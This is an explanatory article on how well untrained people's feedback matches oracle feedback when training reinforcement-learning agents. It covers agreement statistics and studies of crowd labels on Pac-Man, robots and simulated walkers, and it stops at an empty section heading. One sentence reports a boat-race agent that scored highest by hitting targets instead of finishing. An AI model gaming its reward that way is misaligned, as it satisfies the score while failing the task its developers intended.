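# How well untrained people's feedback matches an ideal teacher when they train AI systems

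## Oracles, lay supervisors and the feedback they give

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for what it does. For many tasks nobody can write a rule that produces the right reward, so developers ask people to judge the agent's behaviour instead. Many of these people are lay supervisors, who have no training in machine learning and no expertise in the task. Researchers, however, often build and test their methods with an oracle, a source of feedback that they treat as correct. The oracle is usually a short program that already has the right answer. A method that works with an oracle may fail with lay supervisors, so it matters how much, and where, their feedback differs from an oracle's.

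### Reward and policy

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) used a simplified version of Pac-Man, played on a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and one ghost. The agent moves up, down, left or right. It gains 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the board, and it loses 1 point for each step and 500 if the ghost catches it. These numbers make up the reward function, which defines the task by scoring what the agent does. An agent that clears the board in 12 steps scores 508 points, while one that eats a single pellet and is caught on its fifth step scores −495.

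The agent starts by moving more or less at random. After each step, it updates its estimate of how many points each move in each situation earns in the long run, and it gradually picks moves with high estimates more often. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing a move in each situation. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected point total.

Reward is easy to define in Pac-Man because the game already keeps score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as harder cases. The reward for these tasks would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what people want. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes an agent in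 a boat race whose highest-scoring policy was to hit special targets along the track instead of heading for the finish.

A person can recognise a well-scrambled egg even if they can't write a formula for scoring it or steer a robot's arm through the job. But an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far too many for anyone to watch. Christiano and colleagues therefore fitted a second program, the reward model, to a limited number of human judgements and trained the agent on its scores.

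### Forms of feedback

People can judge an agent's behaviour in several ways, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats them all as choices. The person picks one option from a set, and the learner infers that the behaviour this option represents is at least as good as the behaviour the other options represent.

| Form | What the person does | What the learner infers |
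|---|---|---|
| Praise or blame (evaluative feedback) | Calls an action good or bad just after it | After "good": the agent's behaviour is worth at least as much as what the person expected |
| Preference label | Picks the better of two clips or answers | The chosen one is worth at least as much as the other |
| Correction | Pushes a robot's arm onto another path | The new path is worth at least as much as the result of any other push |
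| Stopping the agent | Presses the off switch | Standing still from that moment is worth at least as much as what the agent was about to do |
| Demonstration | Performs the task | The behaviour shown is worth at least as much as any other |

Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, add advice, an instruction such as "move left" that comes before the action, whereas praise or blame comes after it. Forms of feedback differ in how much effort they require. To give a correction, a person must imagine better behaviour and then show or describe it, as *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, while a comparison only requires looking at what is on the screen.

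The learner has the full list of options only when the feedback is a comparison. With other kinds of feedback, researchers have to guess what the person was choosing from, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to wrong inferences. If someone switches a robot off to save its battery, for example, the learner could mistake this for a judgement on its route.

Praise is especially open to interpretation. Jeon and colleagues take "good" to mean better than expected. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a person's rating as the reward itself. Griffith and colleagues take "right" to mean that the action was the best one in that situation. If a kindly supervisor says "good" after any safe step in Pac-Man, the learner could be designed to interpret it in any of these three ways, and only one is likely to be what the supervisor meant.

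### Preferences as probabilities

People do not always pick the better clip, and a learner needs some model of how often they fail to. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical formula for pairwise comparisons. Write R(A) and R(B) for the total reward in clips A and B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

where β, the rationality constant, sets how closely choices follow the reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows without limit, the person always picks the clip with more reward.

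In clip A, a four-step clip from the Pac-Man game, the agent eats a pellet, so R(A) = 10 − 4 = 6. In clip B, also four steps long, it wanders about, so R(B) = −4. With β = 0.1, the formula gives exp(0.6) / [exp(0.6) + exp(−0.4)] = 1.82 / (1.82 + 0.67), or about 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 should prefer clip A. With β = 1, almost everyone should prefer it.

A reward model runs this calculation backwards, inferring the gap in reward between two clips from how often people disagree about them. If 73 per cent of labels favour clip A, the gap that best explains them is 1, and if 88 per cent do, it is 2. These gaps are on the model's own scale, because the labels can't be used to separate β from the size of the rewards. A teacher that never errs picks A every time, so its labels show which clip is better but not by how much.

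The formula also implies that errors almost never happen when the difference is large. If clip B ended with the ghost catching the player, the chance of a wrong choice at β = 0.1 would be less than one in a billion billion. People make mistakes more often than that, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random, which leaves a 5 per cent chance of a wrong label even when the right answer is obvious.

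For praise and blame, Griffith and colleagues use a simpler model, in which each verdict is right with a fixed probability C. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, set C at 0.7 when they tried the method with volunteers. Starting from even odds, one "good" verdict then makes it 70 per cent likely that a move is a good one, and three make it 93 per cent likely. This calculation holds if the mistakes are random error, meaning that they are independent from one verdict to the next. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher who has misjudged a move once may well misjudge it again. That would be systematic error, and a second and third verdict would then add much less certainty than the calculation implies.

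### Three kinds of oracle

Suppose two safe routes of equal length lead to the last pellet in the Pac-Man game. How the researchers built their oracle determines whether a person who approves of either route has made a mistake.

An oracle can judge actions against a single known policy. Cederborg and colleagues let a learning program play until it had a policy that always won. Their oracle gave praise when an action matched that policy, blame when it did not, and no feedback in situations the program had not met while learning. This standard treats every departure from the policy as an error, and Cederborg and colleagues found that their oracle blamed moves that belonged to a different way of winning. Griffith and colleagues, who had labelled the best moves by hand, avoided this problem by altering the game. Where several moves tied for best, they took 10 points off all but one, so that each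 situation had a single right answer.

The oracle in Christiano and colleagues compares two clips by total reward, adding up the points in each and choosing the one with the larger sum. The two routes to the pellet earn the same, so preferring either one is not a mistake. Preferring a clip with a lower sum is a mistake, whether the difference is 500 points or 1. The sum covers only what happens within the clip, which lasts one or two seconds in this work. Suppose that in one clip Pac-Man eats a pellet and ends up cornered by the ghost, and in another it backs away and eats nothing. The first clip has the larger sum, so a sensible person who prefers the second is counted as wrong. Oracles also differ in how they treat ties. The one in Christiano and colleagues rates the clips as equal, while the basic oracle in *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) chooses the second clip.

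Most answers from a language model have no reward function or optimal policy to check them against, so the reference is the judgment of an expert, a researcher or another model. Any disagreement with that judgment counts as an error, even when the lay rater is right and the reference is wrong. This standard is weaker than a reward function, and it varies with who supplies the judgment.

A related use of language models gives some idea of how much results can shift when a model stands in for a person. In this use, models play the user that an agent talks to, so they serve as conversation partners and not as a standard for human labels. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the same base agent scored 43.90 on a task called Telepathy when GPT-5.6 played the user and 24.39 when Claude Opus 5 did. *UserRL* (2025) replaced the simulated user with five doctoral students in computer science in two of its tasks. The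 agents tended to do better with the students, who sometimes dropped hints despite instructions not to leak answers. Five people is a very small sample, but a simulated user that only judges responses evidently misses some of what real users provide.

### Why researchers simulate teachers

The most obvious reason to use simulated teachers is that human feedback takes time and money. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who took three to five seconds on an average comparison, which added up to between half an hour and five hours of human time per experiment. A simulated teacher answers at once. Lee and colleagues used six of them to compare two learning methods on four tasks, with ten runs for each setting, for a total of 480 training runs. When researchers do use people, they tend to use small groups because of the expense. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*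 (2021), a paper on a method that learns from praise and blame, warns that results from a few people can be misleading by chance alone.

Repeatability matters as much. People learn the game, get tired or bored, and carry habits from one trial into the next, so they teach differently by the time the second method is tested. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, note that researchers can reset a simulated teacher after each experiment and choose its accuracy or availability. A known reward function also lets researchers measure exactly how well the trained agent does, whereas nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head.

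Bignold and colleagues accept that a simulated teacher can only be used on problems that somebody has already solved, because it needs the solution in advance. Oracles are therefore available mainly for tasks where the agent doesn't need a human teacher, and evidence from those tasks has to carry over to the egg and table tasks.

Several groups have tried to make their oracles less perfect. Lee and colleagues start from the total-reward oracle and introduce one flaw at a time. One teacher flips 10 per cent of its labels. Another chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, and a short-sighted one gives a moment ten steps before the end of the clip about a third of the weight of the last. Others skip pairs in which neither clip is good, or call close pairs equal. Both learning methods often did badly with the teachers that gave wrong labels. On a hard task, a four-legged walker, skipping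 pairs or declaring ties produced better agents than the perfect oracle, so an errorless teacher is not always the most useful one. Lee and colleagues say that perhaps no single teacher in the set matches how people behave. *RIME* (2024) drew on the same set three years later. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, list three differences between their oracle and human raters: it gave exact totals, where people find rankings easier, it labelled everything, and it made no mistakes. They tested only the effect of mistakes.

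*Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024) reports a user study and a review of 18 papers on robots that learn from feedback. The researchers took 13 of the papers from three robotics conferences between 2020 and 2022 and added 5 that they regarded as foundational. Three of the 18 used only oracles, ten used oracles and people, and five used only people. So 13 papers, or 72 per cent, used an oracle (the review prints 73). Every oracle was based on known facts about the task or on a fully trained policy, and most were perfect. Only one paper added a faulty oracle, with an error rate of 32.7 per cent, to represent a non-expert.

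In 11 of the 18 papers, the researchers acknowledged that people differ from oracles, typically in one or two respects: people make mistakes, miss movements too slight to see, respond late or not at all, or accept behaviour that is merely good enough. Acknowledging these differences is much less informative than measuring them. The sample is also small and partly hand-picked, so the percentages describe these 18 papers better than they describe the field. Still, 15 of the 18 papers had at least some feedback from humans, which somewhat weakens Krening and Feigh's 2019 complaint that most studies of interactive learning rely on oracles rather than on experiments with people.

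### Two senses of "non-expert"

Participants in these experiments are usually called "non-experts", which can mean that they lack training in machine learning or that they lack knowledge of the task. Krening and Feigh mean the first when they write about letting people without specialised training teach an agent. A nurse who rates a chatbot's medical answers may not know how the ratings change the model, but still see at once which answer would harm a patient. A machine-learning engineer who rates the same answers may understand how the ratings change the model but fail to recognise the harmful answer.

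The studies above mix knowledge of the task with knowledge of the learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues report that their contractors had no understanding of the algorithm. The contractors also got only one or two sentences describing each task, so they had little knowledge of either. The 26 campus volunteers in Cederborg and colleagues played Pac-Man for five minutes and then practised giving feedback on a video, so they had some knowledge of the task, regardless of what they knew about learning algorithms.

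The difference affects which methods can work. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi observe that methods which treat feedback as advice on the policy assume the user knows a near-optimal way to do the task. The user doesn't need to understand machine learning, but one who doesn't know how to do the task well will steer the agent wrong. Bignold and colleagues add that task knowledge can be broad but shallow or deep but narrow, and that it may change while a person watches the agent. Participants with expertise in a subject are also more expensive to hire and harder to find.

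## How agreement with an oracle is measured

The most direct way to compare a person with an oracle is to have both judge the same actions and calculate the match rate, which is the share of actions on which their feedback is the same. A supervisor who watches 100 moves in the Pac-Man game and gives the oracle's verdict on 85 has a match rate of 85 per cent. Whether that is a good result depends on factors the match rate doesn't measure, such as how often the oracle approves.

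### Agreement by chance

Suppose the oracle approves 80 of the 100 moves. A supervisor who says "good" every time, without looking at the screen, matches it on 80 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this kind of luck. *AdversaBench* (2026), a paper in which language models judge the answers of another model, writes it as

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed share of agreement and Pe is the share that two raters would reach if they gave their verdicts independently, each at their own usual rate. The supervisor who always praises would agree with the oracle by chance on 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 of the moves. The observed figure is also 0.8, so kappa is zero. A more attentive supervisor might also praise 80 moves but match the oracle on 90. Chance agreement is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. By the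 convention that *AdversaBench* cites, values above 0.8 count as strong agreement and values from 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. If five people judge a move and four of them call it good, six of the ten possible pairs agree, so the move scores 0.6. Po is the average of these scores over all moves. Pe is the sum of the squares of each verdict's share of the whole set, which again comes to 0.68 when 80 per cent of the verdicts are "good". Fleiss' kappa measures inter-annotator agreement and doesn't involve an oracle, so five people who call the same bad move good raise it.

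Kappa can also make good agreement look bad. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed on 92.6 per cent of their labels, yet Cohen's kappa was only 0.067, because almost all the labels were "correct". Two raters who each answer "correct" 96 per cent of the time would agree on 92.3 per cent of cases by chance, so 92.6 per cent is barely above chance. A version of kappa that adjusts for the imbalance gave 0.853 on the same labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the chance-corrected figures for this reason.

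When one of the two raters is an oracle, there is a case for dropping kappa. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that a correction for chance is irrelevant if the right answers are known. They prefer to assess positive and negative cases separately. Here, sensitivity is the share of good moves that the person praises, specificity is the share of bad moves that the person blames, and balanced accuracy is the average of the two. The supervisor who always praises has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so their balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing. The attentive supervisor praises 75 of the 80 good moves and blames 15 of the 20 bad ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.84.

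This matters more for a learning agent than for a fixed set of answers, because the agent improves. Suppose it now makes 95 good moves in 100, and the attentive supervisor is just as good as before at spotting both good and bad moves. The match rate rises from 90 to 93 per cent and kappa falls from 0.69 to 0.48, while balanced accuracy stays at 0.84.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two judges. Collot and colleagues compared two on 1,000 answers from language models, of which 8.3 per cent broke a rule. The first judge caught 76 per cent of the violations and cleared 85 per cent of the other answers, while the second caught 57 per cent and cleared 92 per cent. The second has the higher match rate (90 against 85 per cent) but the lower balanced accuracy (0.75 against 0.81). Which one is better depends on the job. Collot and colleagues wanted judges that reveal differences between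 models, and they show that a judge multiplies any such difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1. For example, a supervisor with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 will praise 66 per cent of the actions of an agent that acts well 60 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent of the actions of one that acts well 80 per cent of the time, so a gap of 20 points looks like one of 12.

Preference labels largely avoid the problem. Either of two clips may be the better one, so the right answers split about evenly and random guessing matches half of them. A 75 per cent match rate on comparisons is therefore halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. The same rate on praise and blame may be worse than praising everything would achieve.

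### What silence does to the figure

People often don't judge an action at all, and accuracy depends on whether researchers count the actions left unjudged. Suppose a supervisor watches 100 actions, judges 70 of them and gets 63 right. The accuracy is 63 per cent if the researchers divide by all the actions, and 90 per cent if they divide by the judgements given. Both figures are legitimate, but the first also reflects how often the supervisor responds, while the second measures only how often the judgements are right.

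The first count treats a missing verdict like a wrong one. *Explore, Exploit or Listen* (2017) does so openly. It tested a learner with increasingly inaccurate oracles and took the results to indicate how the learner would respond to silence. For many learners, though, a wrong verdict pushes the estimate of a move in the wrong direction, while silence leaves it unchanged.

*Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used separate settings for how often its simulated teachers responded and how often they were right. With a teacher that responded at every step and was right 55 per cent of the time, two of the learning methods did about as well as an agent with no teacher. With a teacher that responded at a tenth of the steps and was right 80 per cent of the time, the paper's own method learned faster than all the other methods. The paper concludes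 that even occasional guidance can greatly speed up learning if it is usually right. Dividing correct responses by all actions gives the first teacher an accuracy of 55 per cent and the second 8 per cent, which ranks the less useful teacher far higher.

### Five measures of a teacher

Huang and colleagues, who also reviewed the 18 robotics papers, proposed describing a teacher with five numbers instead of one. The teacher presses +1 for praise or −1 for blame. For each of N actions, they take a majority vote of the teacher's presses from the start of the action to one second after its end. The result, f, is +1 or −1, or 0 if the teacher pressed nothing or the presses tied. An action is optimal if a fully trained agent would have chosen it. Each action also has a rank r, from 0 for the worst available in that situation to 1 for the best.

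| Measure | What it describes | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often the teacher responds | (actions with f ≠ 0) / N |
| Delay | How long the teacher takes | Mean time from the start of the latest action to the response |
| Accuracy | How well feedback reflects performance | (optimal actions praised + other actions blamed) / N |
| Strictness | How unwilling the teacher is to accept second-best actions | ½ × [mean r of praised actions + mean (1 − r) of blamed actions] |
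| Bias | How far the teacher leans to praise or blame | ½ + ½ × [(praised actions − optimal actions) / N] |

The formula for accuracy divides by all actions, so the supervisor in the example above gets 63 per cent. Huang and colleagues then restate accuracy as the chance of agreeing with a perfect oracle "for each provided feedback", which would be 90 per cent. Comparing their accuracy with a figure from another study requires knowing whether that study divided by all actions or only by those that received feedback.

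Silence affects the bias measure in the same way. Suppose 60 of the 100 actions were optimal and the supervisor praised 56 of the 70 he judged. The formula gives ½ + ½ × (0.56 − 0.60) = 0.48, a slight lean towards blame, even though he praised 80 per cent of the actions he judged.

A more serious flaw in the strictness formula, at least as printed, is that it can give a strict teacher and a lenient one the same score. Suppose five actions have ranks 0 (worst), 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 (best). A strict teacher praises only the best action and blames the other four, whose average rank is 0.375, so strictness is ½ × (1 + 0.625) = 0.81. A lenient teacher blames only the worst action and praises the other four, whose average rank is 0.625, so strictness is ½ × (0.625 + 1) = 0.81. The formula gives a higher score to teachers who praise better actions than they blame, whatever their threshold for praise.

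### One flaw at a time

Huang and colleagues ran a simulation to find out which departures from a perfect oracle matter. They used a standard test game in which a taxi picks up a passenger on a small grid and drops the passenger off elsewhere. The learner combined ordinary reinforcement learning with TAMER, a method that learns to predict a teacher's praise and blame. The perfect oracle was a fully trained agent. The researchers changed one measure at a time, kept the others perfect, and did five training runs of 2,000 games for each setting.

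Less frequent feedback, longer delays and lower accuracy all slowed learning, but leniency did more damage. The simulation set strictness as a threshold, so a less strict oracle praised actions further down the ranking. The agent did much better with the oracle that praised only the best action than with any of the lenient ones, and when the threshold was low enough, it could not learn the task at all. Bias made surprisingly little difference. Its effects varied in the first 250 games, but by the end only the maximum positive bias had held the agent back significantly.

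Huang and colleagues suspect that the small grid and long training period gave the agent time to recover from bias. The way they simulated bias probably contributed too. Their positively biased oracle withheld some deserved blame but never praised a bad action, while a human supervisor who leans towards praise may well also praise bad actions. People also combine several flaws, and Huang and colleagues expect the combined effect to be larger, but they did not test it.

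### Measuring 22 people

The same researchers then measured real teachers' feedback. A robot arm held a plastic cup and had to learn to lower it over a small, stationary, ball-shaped robot. The arm could move in four directions or drop the cup. The oracle came from an agent that succeeded in 90 per cent of 30 consecutive attempts, so it was good but not flawless.

Huang and colleagues recruited 24 people aged 18 to 34 on their campus and paid them $35 each for a session of about an hour and a half. Ten were not studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and nearly all had little or no experience with robots. The researchers excluded two participants for not following instructions, which left 22 in the analysis. After ten minutes of practice, each participant spent 20 minutes watching ten recorded attempts and pressing one button for praise and another for blame.

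No participant behaved like the oracle. About half did not respond to every action. (The paper reports 51 per cent, which is impossible with 22 participants.) Everyone took some time to respond, and accuracy was lower than the oracle's. About 90 per cent were slightly biased towards praise. Because missing responses lower the bias measure, the true bias was probably somewhat stronger than measured. Participants differed more in frequency, delay and accuracy than in bias and strictness.

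Most strictness values fell between 50 and 70 per cent. Huang and colleagues conclude that people were more lenient than the oracle, perhaps because they saw several ways to do the task or wanted to be kind. If they computed strictness with the formula as printed, these values are weak evidence of leniency, because a supervisor who praised and blamed somewhat haphazardly would also score near 50 per cent. People's tendency to praise is better evidence that they accepted second-best actions.

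In the second half of the session, participants used sliders to adjust a simulated oracle until it gave feedback the way they thought they had. Seven of the 22 set the delay to 0.01 seconds or less, and eight set the accuracy to 99 per cent or more. The researchers then used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to check whether people who rated themselves higher on a measure had also scored higher on it.

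| Measure | Correlation of self-report with behaviour | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.634 | 0.002 |
| Accuracy | 0.332 | 0.131 |
| Strictness | −0.011 | 0.962 |
| Delay | −0.154 | 0.494 |

Only bias shows a clear relationship. The researchers left frequency out of the test because the slider did not go below one response per action. Thirteen participants chose that minimum, and five said in interviews that they might have gone lower. With 22 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link for accuracy. Even so, researchers can't rely on asking supervisors how accurate or strict they are.

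A single number per person also does not show change over time. One participant described tolerating failed catches at first so the robot could explore, then giving more blame to push it to catch faster. Huang and colleagues note that their model does not capture this kind of shift.

### Two verdicts or eleven

Many supervisors would rather score an action on a scale than call it good or bad. Scores carry more information but are harder to repeat exactly, which affects any measure of agreement. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, asked 90 online workers to watch a robot arm's attempts to press a button. Half of them rated each action as good or bad, and half gave it a score from zero to ten. There were 200 three-second clips, and the second hundred repeated the first hundred in the same order. The workers were not told about the repetition, and three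 robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice it.

The design measures how far people agree with themselves:

| Scale | What counts as the same | Average self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same verdict | 76.3% |
| Zero to ten | Same mark | 25.2% |
| Zero to ten | Marks at most 1 apart | 58.2% |
| Zero to ten | Marks at most 2 apart | 77.7% |

If marks within two points of each other count as matching, the difference between the scales disappears, and Yu and colleagues conclude that marks are then no less stable than verdicts. But a wider tolerance also makes it easier to agree by chance. Someone picking marks at random would repeat a mark 9 per cent of the time and come within two points of it 40 per cent of the time. A random choice between good and bad would repeat half the time, so the comparison at two points still does not favour the binary scale.

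Self-agreement also limits the match rate. An oracle that judges by a fixed rule gives a clip the same verdict both times, so when a person's two verdicts differ, exactly one can match. The workers on the binary scale changed their verdict on 23.7 per cent of clips. Half of their verdicts on those clips must have been wrong, so their average match rate with any such oracle could not have exceeded about 88 per cent, even on a task as easy to understand as pressing a button.

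Some of this inconsistency was systematic. For 74 of the 90 workers, the average rating changed by more than about a tenth between the two halves, rising for 48 of them. The typical worker's ratings also differed significantly from those of 58 per cent of the other workers on the binary scale and 84 per cent on the eleven-point scale. Part of that difference comes from how people use a scale, since one person may give a 6 and another an 8 to express the same judgement.

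Yu and colleagues also correlated the ratings with the quantities that three learning methods try to estimate from feedback, using values from a trained agent. These quantities were the action's rank, its expected long-run reward relative to the other actions, and how much better it was than what the agent could expect on average in that situation. The researchers found no significant difference between verdicts and marks on any of the three. This kind of correlation suits marks better than a match rate does, because it measures only whether better actions get higher marks, not where the person puts the line between good and bad.

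A learner that expects praise and blame still needs a line between high and low marks. A cut at the middle of the scale can fail because a generous supervisor may give bad moves a 6 and good ones a 9, and a cut at 5 would turn all of these into praise. Yu and colleagues designed a method called STEADY to find the line for each person without an oracle. It splits the person's first 20 marks at their average into a high group and a low group. It then places each new mark in whichever group leaves the two groups further apart, and treats the high group as praise and the low group as blame. If a mark could belong to either group, STEADY moves the lowest mark in the high group down and the highest mark in the low group up. It also gives a mark more weight the further it lies from the opposite group, so the generous supervisor's rare 10 counts for more than a 9.

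To test STEADY, the researchers trained a separate agent on each worker's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot, where the total reward could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on marks processed with STEADY scored on average 4.22 points higher than those trained on binary feedback, 5.12 higher than those trained on the raw marks (shifted so that 5 became zero), and 4.99 higher than those trained on marks cut at the midpoint. The comparison with the midpoint cut is the most informative because it uses the same people and the same marks, whereas the comparison with binary feedback involves two different groups of 45 workers. The researchers also developed STEADY with the same feedback they used to test it, and they tried it on only one task.

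The number of rating categories also affects how closely feedback appears to match a reward function. In *CHARM*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked 46 passers-by in a university building to rate simulated robots on a five-point scale, then reduced the ratings to negative, neutral and positive. On average, 51.79 per cent of these matched the reward function, where random guessing would match a third. The researchers also trained a program to predict people's ratings from the reward alone. It predicted the exact point on the scale 32.59 per cent of the time. With neutral ratings removed, it correctly predicted whether a rating was positive or negative 79.35 per cent of the time.

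### Errors that matter to the learner

Two supervisors with the same match rate can have very different effects on an agent. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 60 of which are the best available. One supervisor judges 80 of the actions correctly but praises the other 20, which are all second-best. Another judges the same 80 correctly and says nothing about the other 20. Huang and colleagues' accuracy formula gives both supervisors 80 per cent. In their simulation, however, praise for second-best actions could stop the agent from learning the task, while skipped blame had little lasting effect unless the supervisor skipped all of it.

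Where the errors fall also matters. If a supervisor in the Pac-Man game is wrong about one move in ten, with the errors scattered across the board, this slows the agent's learning, but later feedback on the same moves will correct most of the damage. A supervisor who errs only in one corner, always praising the step that lets the ghost trap the player, may have the same 90 per cent match rate, but the agent will learn to walk into the trap.

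Feedback can be consistent and sensible and still teach badly. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people scored a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game in which the player must find the only three cards on the table that fit together under the rules. Participants gave correct selections 9.87 on average, so nearly all of them would be rated excellent if they were checked only on whether they recognised the right answer. But they differed in how they gave partial credit for wrong selections. Nine people gave it only for cards that belonged to the solution, seven only for features that satisfied the rules, and twenty for both.

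The researchers fitted a simple formula to each person's marks, used it to score 10 million simulated selections on a smaller version of the game, and trained a separate model on each set of scores. The models' success rates on new boards averaged 62.9 per cent and ranged from 3.2 to 100 per cent. Neither familiarity with machine learning nor experience with the game made a significant difference to how well a participant's model did.

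## Crowds compared with a reward function on simulated robots

How well an agent performs after learning from people's labels ultimately matters more than how often those labels match an oracle's. Researchers can test this directly with simulated robots because the simulator has a reward function. They can train one agent on people's preference labels and another on an oracle's, then score both with that reward function.

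### Early comparisons

Christiano and colleagues ran this test in 2017 on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. For each robot task, people compared 700 pairs of clips, while the oracle compared 350, 700 or 1,400. Depending on the task, the agent needed between one and about two human labels to match each oracle label. In the games, people labelled 5,500 pairs. The agent trained on their labels mostly performed similarly to or slightly worse than one trained on 5,500 oracle labels, and often about as well as one trained on 3,300.

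People did better than the oracle on two tasks because their labels did not simply copy the reward function. For Ant, a four-legged robot, Christiano and colleagues had asked the contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this helped the agent learn. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that moves at random hardly ever passes another car, so it can learn little from the score. People tended to prefer any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their labels beat one trained on the score.

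These results are limited evidence. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the oracle results average five runs on the robots and three in the games. One of the researchers, rather than a contractor, labelled the clips for two of the eight robot tasks. The team also removed the penalty for large motor forces from the robots' reward functions because viewers can't see those forces, which brought the oracle closer to what people can judge. The researchers gave the feedback themselves when they taught a robot to do backflips, so untrained people weren't tested on a task with no ready-made reward function, the kind that most needs human feedback.

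### Fifty votes on every pair

Seven years later, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple reported a much larger comparison in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), using a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to stand, walk or run. For each task they trained one agent on the reward function, one on an oracle's labels and one on a crowd's labels, with the same learning program throughout.

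Each agent practised for 500,000 steps, exploring without a task for the first 10,000. Ten rounds of feedback followed, 20,000 steps apart, with the last at step 190,000. In each round, the reward model was trained on 100 labelled pairs of clips, chosen because several copies of the model differed in their predictions about them. The oracle again compared the clips' total rewards and declared a tie only if the totals were equal.

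The crowd was 2,033 people in 46 countries, who gave about 280,000 judgements. Fifty people saw each pair of clips, along with a description of the task. They could choose the first, the second, "equal" or "cannot tell", and the majority answer became the label.

Metcalf and colleagues scored each agent by dividing its return (its total reward) by the return of the agent trained on the reward function at the same stage, then averaging this ratio over a period of training. A score of 1 means that learning from labels worked as well as learning from the reward function.

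| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate in the first round | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Score after the first round only: crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Score after the first round only: oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Score up to step 190,000: crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Score up to step 190,000: oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Score from step 190,000 to 500,000: crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
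| Score from step 190,000 to 500,000: oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

After one round of feedback, agents trained on the crowd's labels did better on all three tasks than agents trained on the oracle's. Over the whole feedback period, the two groups did about equally well. After the last round, the oracle's agents did better, by a wide margin on standing and a smaller one on walking and running. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people's labels are better than an oracle's at the start of training and worse at the end, and that an oracle is a fair substitute for people until the final round.

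The late gap opened after feedback had ended, while each agent practised for its last 310,000 steps against a fixed reward model. The crowd's last labels may have been poor, or the reward model may have picked up flaws in earlier rounds that only mattered once the agent had practised long enough to encounter them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because the agents produced different clips after the first round. In later rounds the crowd judged clips from the agent it had trained and wasn't asked to judge those from the oracle's agent.

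### Reading the match rates

The match rates are for the majority vote of 50 people, and one person would probably match the oracle less often. If each person picked the better clip 60 per cent of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority would be right about nine times in ten. Careless mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain the remaining mismatches, which are more likely to be ties, pairs so close that the vote could have gone either way, or pairs on which most people disagree with the oracle. A developer who collects one vote per pair would get careless mistakes as well.

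Ties lower the match rate too. The oracle never declared a tie in the first round, so every pair the crowd called equal counted as a mismatch. If the crowd had called 20 of every 100 pairs equal, its match rate could not have exceeded 0.80. The 0.58 for running would then mean that it agreed with the oracle on 58 of the 80 pairs where it made a choice, or about 73 per cent. Calling two clips equally bad is also reasonable when both show a robot flailing on the floor.

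Metcalf and colleagues also argue that similar performance doesn't require a high match rate. Their main example is running, which had the lowest match rate and the smallest difference between the two agents after the first round. But running is the hardest of the three tasks, and even the agent with the reward function learns it slowly. A score near 1 soon after the first labels may therefore only mean that all the agents were still bad at running. The running score at that stage evidently did not depend much on the quality of the labels. In a separate test, an agent that learned from the 100 pairs people agreed on least still scored 0.87 on running, compared with 0.44 on standing and 0.49 on walking.

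Early in training on the walking task, the crowd disagreed with the oracle on a quarter of the pairs, yet its agent scored 0.18 higher than the oracle's. This suggests that a fair amount of disagreement can be harmless, or even useful, at that stage. Over all the rounds, however, standing had the lowest match rate of the three tasks and by far the largest final gap in score. Walking had the highest match rate, but not the smallest gap. Three tasks are too few to show how closely match rate and the final gap are related.

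### Ties as useful information

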